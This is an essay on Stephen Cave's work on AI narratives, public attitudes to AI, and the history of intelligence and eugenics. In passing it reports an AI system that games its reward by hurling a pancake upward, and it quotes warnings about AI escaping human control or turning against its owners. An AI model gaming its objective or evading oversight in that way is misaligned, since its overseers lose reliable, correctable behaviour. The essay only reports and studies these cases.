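# Stephen Cave on stories about AI, the history of intelligence, and AI's present and long-term risks

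## Stephen Cave's career and the Cambridge institutes he has led

Stephen Cave is a philosopher and former British diplomat who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Cambridge. He became executive director of the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, and he now also co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which includes the centre and two others. Much of his research is about AI narratives, meaning stories about intelligent machines. The term covers fiction, such as films and novels with robots, and non-fiction, such as a news report about a new chatbot or an economist's forecast of how many jobs AI will replace.

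Cave took a PhD in philosophy at Cambridge, then spent nearly a decade in the Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat before returning to writing and academic work, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Stephen Cave*. His book *Immortality*, about the human wish to live for ever, came out in 2012, and he has kept up that interest alongside AI. In 2023 he published *Should You Choose to Live Forever?*, a debate with the American philosopher John Martin Fischer in which Cave takes the negative side. His objections include that people would suffer endless boredom and that decades of extra life could wreck education systems and career structures. He also asks what AI would do to the institutions around it.

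### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The centre is older than Cave's job there. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had granted £10 million for a new centre on the opportunities and dangers of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked on the proposal, was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that studies threats to humanity's future, including pandemics and climate change. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the centre was planned to run for ten years. He also named the people in charge at each university: the philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College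 London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

Several of these people were already thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats people only at arithmetic. The university argued that the idea should be taken seriously because human-level intelligence already exists in brains, so engineers may one day build it in computers. A machine would not share the brain's limited memory or slow chemistry, so it might well surpass the human level. The university added that some researchers expected human-level AI within the century.

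Stephen Hawking spoke at the centre's launch on 19 October 2016. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* has the full speech. Hawking warned that AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours, but also that it could bring autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for a few people to oppress the many, none of which requires superintelligence. The centre's official remit was as broad, and the University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first centre of its kind to examine both risks and benefits in the short and long term.

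It began with seven projects. Between them, the university's launch report and Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* name the value alignment problem (how to make an AI system's goals match what people want), kinds of intelligence, autonomous weapons, trust and transparency, responsible innovation, the question of whether AI systems could be agents or persons, and a project on science, value and the future of intelligence. Stories appear in none of the seven titles. They do appear in the five programmes into which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence later grouped its work:

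- *Kinds of intelligence*, which studies machines, humans and other animals together.
- *AI: Futures and responsibility*, on how to keep the long-term development of AI safe. The centre runs it jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
- *AI: Narratives and justice*, on the cultural settings that affect how people see and build AI, and what follows for diversity and social justice.
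- *AI: Trust and society*, on the effects of AI systems in use today, with fairness, accountability and democracy as the main concerns.
- *AI: Innovation & Praxis*, on how people create AI and how they create things with it.

The centre worked with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on its research on narratives. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* describes the partners' aim as finding out which stories influence public debate about AI and how these might shape people's ideas of what it can do. REF 2021's *AI narratives*, a record of the research and its grants, lists DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company, as a funder that gave £175,000. DeepMind has an obvious interest in how the public sees AI, though its funding is not evidence of bias.

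Cave started on 4 July 2016, about three months before the launch. Price was academic director. Cave was executive director and, according to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*, oversaw the researchers in all five programmes. He also did his own research and dealt with government. Harry Armstrong, then head of futures at the innovation foundation Nesta, interviewed him a few months into the job. In *AI* (Armstrong, 2017), Cave argues for hiring lawyers and philosophers alongside computer scientists because no single discipline owned the question of AI's impact, and because people from different fields first had to learn to talk to each other.

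At that point, Cave was not very worried about robots with machine guns. He thought it at least as big a risk that the public would turn against AI, as it had against genetically modified crops, and so lose the benefits. He also worried about dependence on AI. If family doctors did little more than type symptoms into a diagnostic program and read out the answer, a health service might as well drop them, and it would then be unclear who still knew any medicine. He said societies can steer technology through regulation and professional norms, such as a kind of Hippocratic oath for AI developers, rather than simply letting it happen to them.

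### Evidence to the House of Lords

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed a committee to look into the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. The centre sent it written evidence, and the committee visited Cambridge that November.

The University of Cambridge describes the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study it submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British university research. Universities gain money and standing by showing influence in these documents, so they have a strong incentive to give high estimates of it. By this account, the centre argued for a new body to govern AI. Price had already made a similar suggestion to a House of Commons committee, and in 2016 the MPs agreed with him and recommended a standing commission on AI.

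The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded in *AI in the UK* (2018) that Parliament should not regulate AI as such at that stage, and that existing regulators could best handle it in their own sectors if they had the money and powers. The committee proposed five principles as the basis of a shared ethical framework, which could support later regulation if needed. It also wanted the government to convene a global summit on norms for AI.

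The government was already setting up a governance body that would advise rather than regulate, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Cave's own influence is best documented here. Cora Govett, a senior official in the department responsible, wrote in a testimonial for the case study that Cave had "heavily shaped" the new body's early programme of work and had helped her team establish the need for it. A testimonial requested by a university will be friendly, but Govett was in a position to know, and she is specific about what he did. The university acknowledges that the Cambridge centre was one of many organisations lobbying for such a body, so it is hard to say whether the government would have acted differently without Cambridge.

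The committee did share Cave's concern about public narratives about AI, though it may not have got it from him. Its report has a section on them, and the peers judged many of the current hopes and fears to be "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines and decided that the real opportunities and risks were far more mundane, but still pressing.

Some peers now see this very differently. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate by calling the advent of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. In his question to the government, he quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future AI systems that might escape human control, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The Lords debated superintelligent AI again three weeks later.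 The government's position had changed less than the mood in the Lords. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister replies that the government is ready to take further action but declines to speculate about legislation.

### Desirable Digitalisation

Cave's largest project with a partner abroad, "Desirable Digitalisation: Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures", is a joint programme between Cambridge and the University of Bonn that began in 2022. He leads it with the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel. That February, the University of Bonn (2022) announced that the German foundation Stiftung Mercator had awarded the programme €3.8 million. The money covers five years, according to the University of Bonn's *What does artificial intelligence do to us*.

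The programme is about harms that AI already causes, such as racial bias in healthcare algorithms and misinformation that erodes trust in democracies. Its researchers study how engineers could design AI responsibly from the start, with social justice and ecological sustainability as the main tests. The European Commission was then negotiating its AI Act, which was to require checks on how AI systems affect fundamental rights and values, and the research could help work out what those checks involve. On the programme's website, Desirable Digitalisation, the organisers list the questions that the Act raises as part of their research.

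Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge colleague who has co-written many of Cave's AI papers, said the guiding idea is that different groups want different things from technology, and researchers must find out what people want before anyone releases it. This is a demanding rule if taken literally, since technology companies mostly release a product first and then learn from the complaints. There is no agreed measure of "just and sustainable" AI, so it is hard to tell how far the programme has achieved its aims. The AI Act became law in 2024, well before the five years were up, so the later research can inform only how regulators and companies apply it.

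### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

In November 2023 Cambridge brought the Leverhulme Centre and two other centres together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as director. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from which the Leverhulme Centre had originally come. The other was the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems, such as software that lets people with paralysis type by moving their eyes. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* gives the institute's purpose as making sure that people use new technologies for the good of humankind. The plan was for people who build AI to work with those who study its effects.

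Cave's argument for the institute rests on what he called the "lesson of history". Earlier waves of technology raised incomes and let more people live than ever before, but they also did huge harm. His main example is the last industrial revolution, which he thinks fuelled communism and fascism, colonial expansion and the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere. Technology is now changing faster and on a larger scale. He says people have grown used to the speed but find it hard to imagine that their political systems, or the relative peace of a country like the UK, could change too. He thinks this is complacent. In the BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, he said technology can provoke the collapse of democracy and all-out war, among other things.

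Cave's argument relies heavily on one very large example, and historians would dispute parts of it. European colonial expansion began some three centuries before the steam engine, so industry can at most have sped it up. The argument also doesn't show how likely a disaster is, and Cave adds that neither triumph nor calamity is inevitable. It does support the more modest conclusion that stable societies have broken down during technological change before and that planners should allow for it. Cave doesn't need to assume superintelligence to reach this conclusion, because factories upended politics without having goals of their own.

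He concluded from this that lawmakers need some idea of what AI will be able to do in five or ten years, or they will end up regulating technology that nobody uses any more.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity still has the same three centres, but its leadership has changed. Its 2026 staff list, *People*, lists Cave as co-director of the institute and academic director of the Leverhulme Centre. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, has taken over his old post of executive director, an appointment the institute announced in *Dr Rachel Adams*.

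### Three claims

Cave's writing on AI repeatedly makes three claims. Someone could accept one and reject the others, and each relies on a different kind of evidence.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says on its *Stephen Cave* page that stories shape AI, because how people talk about a new technology can affect how engineers develop it, how governments regulate it and what the public thinks of it. The 2020 book *AI Narratives*, which Cave co-edited, traces stories about AI back to antiquity.

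Cave also told Armstrong that Western philosophy has a long tradition of holding that the intelligent should rule, and that men had used this idea to justify denying women the vote. If he is right, calling a machine intelligent, or more intelligent than people, brings in assumptions about who deserves power.

The last is that present concerns about AI, such as biased algorithms, are connected to long-term ones, such as the dangers of far more capable AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2019 paper that research planning and policy should not separate the two. Many researchers treat them as different subjects with different experts.

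## How stories about intelligent machines affect the technology

Cave thinks stories about AI influence who becomes an engineer, as well as affecting engineers, governments and the public. He and six co-authors describe these four effects in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of the narratives project that his centre ran with the society.

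Cave and his co-authors note that most people know little about how AI works and so judge it by the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. Stories that promise too much can draw research money away from less glamorous fields, and the public loses confidence when the machines disappoint. False fears can put people off useful systems. Politicians may believe either kind of story themselves, or respond to voters who do, and then regulate the wrong thing.

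Nuclear power is their clearest example. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic agency, promised energy "too cheap to meter", and critics were still citing this as an inflated claim decades later. But some people at the project's workshops thought fear of nuclear technology had done some good by helping the industry build safety into its culture. So a story can exaggerate a danger and still be useful. The Royal Society's launch statement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), is less careful about this. It calls for more varied portrayals of AI to "secure public confidence" in the technology's potential, but whether the public should have that confidence depends on how safe the technology is.

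The evidence here is mostly expert opinion. More than 150 people attended four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018, and Cave and his co-authors summarised what they heard without attempting a systematic review. They also said a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers was still needed.

### Four hopes and the fears paired with them

In a 2019 article, "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality", Cave and Dihal sorted Western stories in English into four hopes about AI, each with its own fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), summarise the scheme:

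- *Immortality and inhumanity.* AI could help people live much longer, but someone who pursues an ever longer life may lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- *Ease and obsolescence.* Machines could take over the work that people don't want to do, and then the work that people need in order to earn a living.
- *Gratification and alienation.* AI could entertain people and keep them company so well that they stop wanting each other's company.
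- *Dominance and uprising.* AI could give a country powerful weapons, which might then turn on their owners.

Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable, because the conditions that would fulfil each one also make the bad outcome possible. In a lecture summary, Dihal argues that the machines would need humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and that those qualities would also let them choose not to do it. For example, a robot army clever enough to win a war by itself would also be clever enough to change sides.

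This explanation works well for uprising but badly for obsolescence. Power looms put weavers out of work even though looms can't make choices. Whether a machine brings ease or obsolescence depends mostly on who owns it and who gets the money, so the same machine can bring ease to its owner and obsolescence to a worker at the same time. Alienation doesn't require a disobedient machine either, since a perfectly obedient companion would cause it. The four pairs of hopes and fears are a good way to sort stories, but each hope goes wrong for its own reasons.

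### Immortality and mind uploading

The 2014 film *Transcendence* is about the first pair. Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying, and his wife Evelyn, also a researcher, uploads his mind to an AI system he built. The uploaded Will outlives his body, as Evelyn hoped, but he becomes dictatorial, and she gives her life to shut him down. Uploading saves Will but also makes him dangerous, because a mind that runs on computers can spread and grow in ways that a mind in a human body cannot.

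Cave edited the collection *AI Narratives* (2020) with Dihal and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon. His chapter on mind uploading compares non-fiction by the technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with novels by William Gibson, Greg Egan, Pat Cadigan and others. He identifies three elements in the non-fiction: boundless wish fulfilment, technology that improves exponentially, and a person who survives the upload. The novelists question all three, and Cave groups their doubts into problems of identity (is the upload the same person?), stability (would a digital mind hold together?) and substrate (what would it have to run on?).

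Henrickson (2020), who reviewed the book, reports Cave's view that storytelling in non-fiction about uploading has helped the idea win public support. The novelists who write about uploading are sceptical of it, although people usually blame novels and films for far-fetched ideas about AI.

The identity problem is easiest to see if the original person survives. Suppose a machine scans Evelyn's brain without harming her and starts up a copy. Evelyn is still sitting in the chair, so the copy seems to be somebody else, however much it remembers of her life. If the scan had killed her, the copy would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how her death could make it Evelyn. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this worry seriously, but in *Uploading* (2014) he also gives an argument for optimism and treats gradual uploading as a separate case. If surgeons replaced Evelyn's neurons one at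 a time with electronic parts that did the same job, there would be no obvious moment at which she stopped being Evelyn.

Cave's doubts go back to his book *Immortality*, which divides the ways people deny death into four kinds of story: staying alive, bodily resurrection, the soul, and legacy through children or works. In *Interview with Stephen Cave (author and philosopher)*, he describes mind uploading as a technological equivalent of the soul, because the person supposedly leaves the body behind. He objects that the mind depends on the brain. Brain damage can destroy memories, values and a sense of humour, which would be odd if a soul preserved them.

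This is a good argument against souls and a weaker one against uploading. Someone like Kurzweil can agree that a mind needs a physical machine but deny that the machine has to be made of neurons. The identity problem is harder for him to answer.

*Immortality* also raises a difficulty for Cave's causal claim. He says in the interview that early champions of science such as Francis Bacon were selling immortality, and that more money than ever now goes into efforts to live longer. But if people everywhere fear death, as he argues, that fear could produce both the stories and the research, and the stories might have very little effect by themselves.

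### Older stories and stories from other countries

Most of *AI Narratives* is about fiction. The chapters in the first part each cover a period, starting with ancient Greece, and those in the second each cover a modern theme, such as slavery or parenthood. The editors argue that stories about intelligent machines are "the backdrop against which AI systems are being developed" and against which people judge them.

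Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas begin with Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden maidens with minds and voices wait on Hephaestus, the god of smiths. They conclude that people already imagined such machines as artificial slaves, ranked above an oar and below a human. Dihal follows this idea into modern fiction. In her reading, stories of robot uprisings have little to do with technology and come from much older accounts of people who used other intelligent people as tools. She may well be right about where the fear of robots rebelling comes from, but that fear could still turn out to describe a real problem with machines.

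In the last chapter, Gabriel Recchia analyses film subtitles by computer. The collection he used covers more than 100,000 films, according to the Royal Society, and the word "control" often appears in films about AI. Recchia points out that real systems go wrong differently from the ones on screen. In one of his examples, an AI system rewarded for keeping a pancake in the air throws it as high as it can. Films instead show circuits malfunctioning and robots rebelling, and he thinks screenwriters are overlooking good plots in the way real systems fail.

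Henrickson admired the book but complained that its contributors return to the same examples, such as *Blade Runner*, and rarely cite each other. She thought none of them deals properly with the possibility that machines could have an intellectual life independent of humans, and she found the analyses less imaginative than the subject deserved. She also wanted more on non-fiction. This last complaint matters most for the thesis, because a minister deciding what to regulate has probably come across forecasts and talk of an AI race more often than novels such as Greg Egan's.

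*AI Narratives* covers only the English-speaking West. In *Imagining AI*, Cave and Dihal (2023) collected chapters on how other regions and cultures picture intelligent machines, using sources from ancient philosophy to recent science fiction and policy documents. They object that Hollywood dominates ideas of AI well beyond the United States, although many cultures imagined such machines long before anyone could build one. Topics include how Chinese and American visions of AI differ.

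Cave and his colleagues mention Japan more than any other example. British newspapers often illustrate AI with the Terminator, whereas the best-known Japanese equivalent is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that began in 1952, is friendly too. Cave and his colleagues add that people in Japan and South Korea feel much more positive than Britons about AI as a friend. One would expect this difference whether stories shape attitudes or attitudes shape stories, and the countries differ in many other ways.

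### What the British public thought

*Scary Robots* is the most direct attempt by Cave's group to measure how far the public shares these hopes and fears. Cave and colleagues used an online panel that the market research agency GfK managed for the BBC, and weighted the 1,078 responses to represent the UK population. The 85% of respondents who said they had heard of AI then read eight statements, one for each hope and fear, in random order and without labels identifying them as hopes or fears. The table counts people as excited if they scored a statement 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale and as concerned if they scored it 1 to 3. Its last column also uses the 8-to-10 cut-off.

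| Statement | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace us in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
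| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI to other humans | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: AI strengthens our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The result for gratification surprised Cave and his colleagues, because they had written a wholly positive statement about a friend who is always ready to listen. They take this as a sign that people notice the fear behind the hope. That seems somewhat plausible, since some respondents also wrote about humans being replaced.

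Their other evidence for the pairs is weaker. They say that awareness of each hope was broadly similar to awareness of the fear paired with it. But immortality (19%) is closer to alienation (20%) than to its partner, inhumanity (13%), and awareness of uprising and dominance differs by 14 percentage points. They also admit to a mistake in wording the statement about obsolescence, which mentions relationships and socialising. Those belong under alienation, so the two fears overlap.

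The survey can't show that stories caused any of this. When respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, which could reflect what they had seen in films. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

Differences between groups don't settle the question either. More men than women had heard the uprising story (48% against 39%), and Cave and his colleagues suggest this is because writers and studios have mostly aimed science fiction at boys. But people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard it than better-off people (39% against 47%), even though British tabloids constantly put pictures of the Terminator next to news about AI. If those pictures had much effect and poorer people read more tabloids, one would expect the opposite.

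In the interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts name science fiction as the strongest influence on the public, and *The Terminator* is their most common example. But they are judging what influences other people, and they can easily overrate science fiction's effect because *The Terminator* is so memorable.

The survey also dates from several years before ChatGPT. Few respondents can have had a long conversation with a machine, but many Britons now have. If people judge AI partly by what they have used, as the Royal Society report assumes, films should matter less than they did in 2018. The research still lacks an experiment that shows different stories to different people and measures their opinions some months later.

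Regardless of where the fears came from, about 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?"

### Engineers who grew up on science fiction

Cave now prefers the word "mythology" to "narratives". In *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave* (2026), a Good Robot podcast interview about his and Dihal's book on AI's origin myths, he defines a mythology as a large set of often contradictory stories that explain the world and express what it should be like. He names two ways this mythology has real effects.

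One way these stories affect the technology is that developers try to make science fiction come true. Cave says that many leading figures in AI admit that science fiction shaped them as children. Some wanted to be Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Isaac Asimov's stories, and others wanted to build the first HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He adds that Google has named many of its office rooms after science fiction.

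Such people certainly exist, but their memories are weak evidence that the stories had this effect. A child who loves machines is likely to read Asimov and to study engineering, and might have become the same engineer without the books. The room names show only what the staff enjoy. HAL is also an odd example, because it kills most of the crew. Anyone who left the film wanting to build a machine like HAL ignored the story's warning. If engineers read this selectively, writing better stories for them may not have the effect Cave wants.

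Dihal gives another example in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules meant to keep his fictional robots safe. She finds this slightly terrifying because Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device. The reference shows that someone in the Navy knew the stories, but not whether they affected the design of any weapon.

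### Who becomes an AI engineer

Cave's other route has more evidence behind it. He argues that the long association between computing and masculinity puts women off the field and makes it harder for them to do well there. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues measured how strongly films repeat this association. Among 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, they found 142 with AI in them, released between 1920 and 2020. Of these, 86 showed characters who make AI, 116 in total.

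Nine of the 116 were female, or 8%. The total includes robots, aliens and whole corporations, but the share is similar among the humans alone, who were 88 men and seven women. The first woman was Frau Farbissina, in *Austin Powers* (1997). Five of the nine were a man's employee, wife or daughter. Of the 38 geniuses, 37 were male.

The same group discusses these stereotypes in "Shuri in the sea of dudes", a chapter of *Feminist AI* (2023), which Cave co-edited. Shuri, a scientist in *Avengers: Infinity War*, is one of the nine. Another common figure is the man who builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a private wish, such as replacing a dead relative or having an ideal lover. The group calls this "womb envy", a phrase from a 1973 survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill.

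Men made up 78% of the real AI workforce at the time of the study and 92% of the one shown in films, so films seem to exaggerate the gender imbalance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the films cover a century and the workforce figure is recent.

The harder question is whether any of this changes who studies AI. Steinke (2017), in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals*, argues that popular media have both created and perpetuated the stereotype of science and engineering as men's work. Cave and colleagues cite three further pieces of evidence:

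- In a British survey of 1,000 women, 18% gave "perceptions" as the main reason why women are put off working in technology.
- Nearly two-thirds of women in science and technology jobs told another survey that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, had been a role model. One of the organisations behind that survey was 21st Century Fox, whose own studio made the programme.
- Bian and colleagues found that women lose interest in a field when they hear that it requires brilliance.

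The last is the best evidence, because it concerns how women's interest changes after they hear a particular message. If films present AI as work for geniuses, and nearly every genius on screen is a man, it is reasonable to expect some women to lose interest in the field. But Bian and colleagues studied messages about careers, and a film about Iron Man may have a different effect. The timing doesn't clearly support a link either, since films had no female AI scientists before 1997 and a few afterwards, yet women's share of Britain's AI workforce was falling by 2019. Nine characters are too few to prove much either way. When the University of Cambridge announced the results, it said that the stereotype "may contribute" to the shortage of women, but it also reported the researchers' firmer claim that such portrayals affect career aspirations and recruitment, which a count of film characters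 can't establish by itself.

### Regulation

Nobody in this literature has measured how stories affect laws. *Transcendence* is again the best example of a film entering serious debate. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used it as the occasion for an article in the *Independent*, which asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. The film gave the four a reason to write that month and gave people a reason to read the article, though the four probably didn't get their opinions from it.

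It is also hard to decide which stories mislead lawmakers, because calling a fear exaggerated requires a forecast of what the technology will do, and the study of stories can't provide one. In 2018 the Royal Society report said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, and warned that implausible AI in fiction could distract people from present problems such as biased algorithms. The House of Lords committee took much the same view that year. AI has since advanced far faster than participants in the workshops expected, and by January 2026 peers were debating superintelligence.

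## Intelligence, eugenics and race in ideas of AI

Cave thinks the history of the word "intelligence" affects what people expect from AI. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) treats intelligence as a value-laden concept, which philosophers also call "thick", meaning one that judges as well as describes. Calling a man cruel, for example, both reports what he does and condemns it. Cave leaves aside what intelligence is and examines what people have used the concept for. He finds that they have often used it to justify some groups ruling others.

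### From Aristotle to the US Army

Plato proposed that philosophers should be kings, a radical idea in a city that had tried democracy. His pupil Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the society he lived in. In the *Politics*, he argued that people who possess reason are born to rule and others to obey. He believed that men who use their minds have more reason than men who work with their bodies, men more than women, and humans more than other animals. He also held that someone who lacks reason is a slave by nature and is better off with a master.

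*Intelligence* (Cave, 2017), an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, described this idea as running through Western thought from Plato to Theresa May. Cave qualifies this in the 2020 paper, saying that for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Christians valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed to rule by God's will or by birth. The idea returned from the seventeenth century onwards, mainly for political reasons. Republicans who wanted to remove hereditary rulers needed another way to decide who should govern, and Thomas Jefferson wanted a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent. Meanwhile, European colonisers needed a justification for conquest and slavery.

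European colonisers ranked peoples by mental ability, with themselves at the top. They argued that those below them couldn't govern themselves, so Europeans had a right, and perhaps even a duty, to take their land. Guns and ships made the conquests possible, and Europeans also pointed to them as proof of their superior minds. According to the historian Michael Adas, whom Cave cites, Victorians used the supposed backwardness of the Tasmanians to justify exterminating them.

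Nineteenth-century scientists wanted numbers to support the ranking. They first measured skulls, but by mid-century the results had discredited this method. Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, then tried to measure mental ability directly, using reaction times and other measures. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he set out to show that ability is inherited and determines who succeeds in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving a population by controlling who has children, and he wanted to discourage poor people from having them.

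In his interview with The Good Robot, Cave explains why Darwin mattered so much here. Philosophers such as Locke and Kant wrote about the mind or the faculty of reason as something that everyone has. Darwin drew attention to small inherited differences within a species, and Galton looked for the same differences in mental ability. From then on, intelligence was something that people had more or less of. (In the *Aeon* essay, Cave had said that Kant reached essentially the same conclusion as Aristotle about natural masters and slaves, which is hard to square with this.)

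In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first test that resembles a modern IQ test. He gave children short tasks and worked out each child's "mental age", so that schools could find those far enough behind to need special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement adapted the test to rank everyone else, which Binet hadn't designed it to do. Lewis Terman of Stanford published a revised version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916 and treated the scores as a measure of inborn ability. He predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

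During the First World War, this group persuaded the US Army to let them test 1.75 million recruits. The Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to place "Nordic" Europeans at the top, Black Americans at the bottom and other Europeans in between. He also created the SAT, the American college entrance test. Cave thinks Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe as Nazism was growing. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless. By then eugenics was a powerful movement, and the *Aeon* essay puts the number of forced sterilisations in California alone at 20,000.

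Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and this history doesn't show whether modern tests measure anything real. He says that the eugenicists' use of the concept doesn't discredit the whole field of mental testing, and he doesn't want people to stop using the word "intelligence". Intelligence tests have sometimes had egalitarian aims. At 11, Cave sat the 11-Plus, an exam that decided which kind of secondary school an English child would attend. It was meant to find bright children from every class, but those who passed came disproportionately from better-off White families.

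John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, when they could have called the field "cybernetics" or "automata studies". In the interview *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence* (Cave and Cammers-Goodwin, 2024), Cave suggests that they were trying to benefit from the prestige that intelligence testing had given the word "intelligence". McCarthy later said he wanted to avoid association with cybernetics and its founder, Norbert Wiener. This explains why he rejected "cybernetics" better than why he picked "artificial intelligence", so Cave may still be right about why the name caught on.

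### Five possible effects on AI

Cave suggests five ways this history might still affect AI, which he calls lines of enquiry. They all depend on his assumption that the old biases about intelligence survive. He has some evidence for this, since researchers have found that groups as different as American students and Dutch teachers associate race with intelligence.

One suggestion is that people in AI overvalue intelligence. Writing about AI in 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek said that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. An open letter signed by some 8,000 people repeated the claim. Cave replies that for most of the last two thousand years people would very likely have thought this plainly false. Even Galton believed that achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability. The claim becomes true if "intelligence" covers every human talent,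 but then we learn very little from it. People in power still rank others by intelligence. In Unseen Histories' *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan*, the historian mentions Elon Musk's call for "high-IQ revolutionaries" to reform the US government and Donald Trump's description of Somalis as "low-IQ people".

Cave thinks this overvaluing also keeps people out of the field. He cites Leslie and colleagues, who found that American academic disciplines that emphasise brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. People in these disciplines may be biased, or women may perform worse because they fear confirming a stereotype, or they may decide to go elsewhere. Cave also cites research showing that managers favoured men over equally performing women more strongly in organisations that pride themselves on meritocracy. This exclusion is the best supported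 of the five effects, and it agrees with Bian and colleagues' findings on women's interest. But disciplines differ in many ways besides their attitude to brilliance, and Cave only hypothesises that excitement about AI makes the problem worse.

Cave's point about mastering nature is more speculative. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has spoken of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave connects this with the colonial idea that clever people tame nature with machines. He suggests that the promise of a technical fix may comfort people and make them less willing to cut their consumption. That could well happen, but he gives no evidence that it has. The argument also works badly for disease, his other example, because few people think eradicating smallpox was a mistake.

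### Professional jobs

Cave suspects that people focus too much on lawyers, journalists and other professionals because of the same history. Intelligence has long been the mark of the professional class, so when people hear that a machine is intelligent, they expect it to take a professional's job. He accepts that they may be partly right, but asks whether the concern is proportionate when AI is more likely to harm people who are already marginalised. *Stephen Cave contemplates "Intelligence as Ideology"* (Parrish and McNeil, 2019) reports a lecture in which he made the same point and discussed policing algorithms and software that sorts CVs.

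Research from 2026 gives the worry about skilled work more support than it had when Cave was writing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but it detected no effect on the total number of jobs (*Generative AI*, October 2026). Canadian evidence is less clear, as Head Topics reports that youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

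So far, AI seems to affect beginners more than established professionals. Those who expected AI to reach office work were right, but Cave also had reason to doubt that the existing elite would suffer most. Employment figures aren't enough to settle his wider comparison, because an algorithm can cause someone to lose their benefits without losing a job.

### Fear of superintelligence

Cave traces this fear to Aristotle's idea that the more intelligent are natural masters. People who have absorbed that idea will expect very intelligent machines to become masters too. He notes that H. G. Wells made the same connection in *The War of the Worlds*, with Martians instead of machines. He also quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who observed that the loudest voices debating the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. Cave argues that these men have the most to lose, because if intelligence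 entitles someone to rule, they must either give way to a cleverer machine or abandon the idea that justifies their own position.

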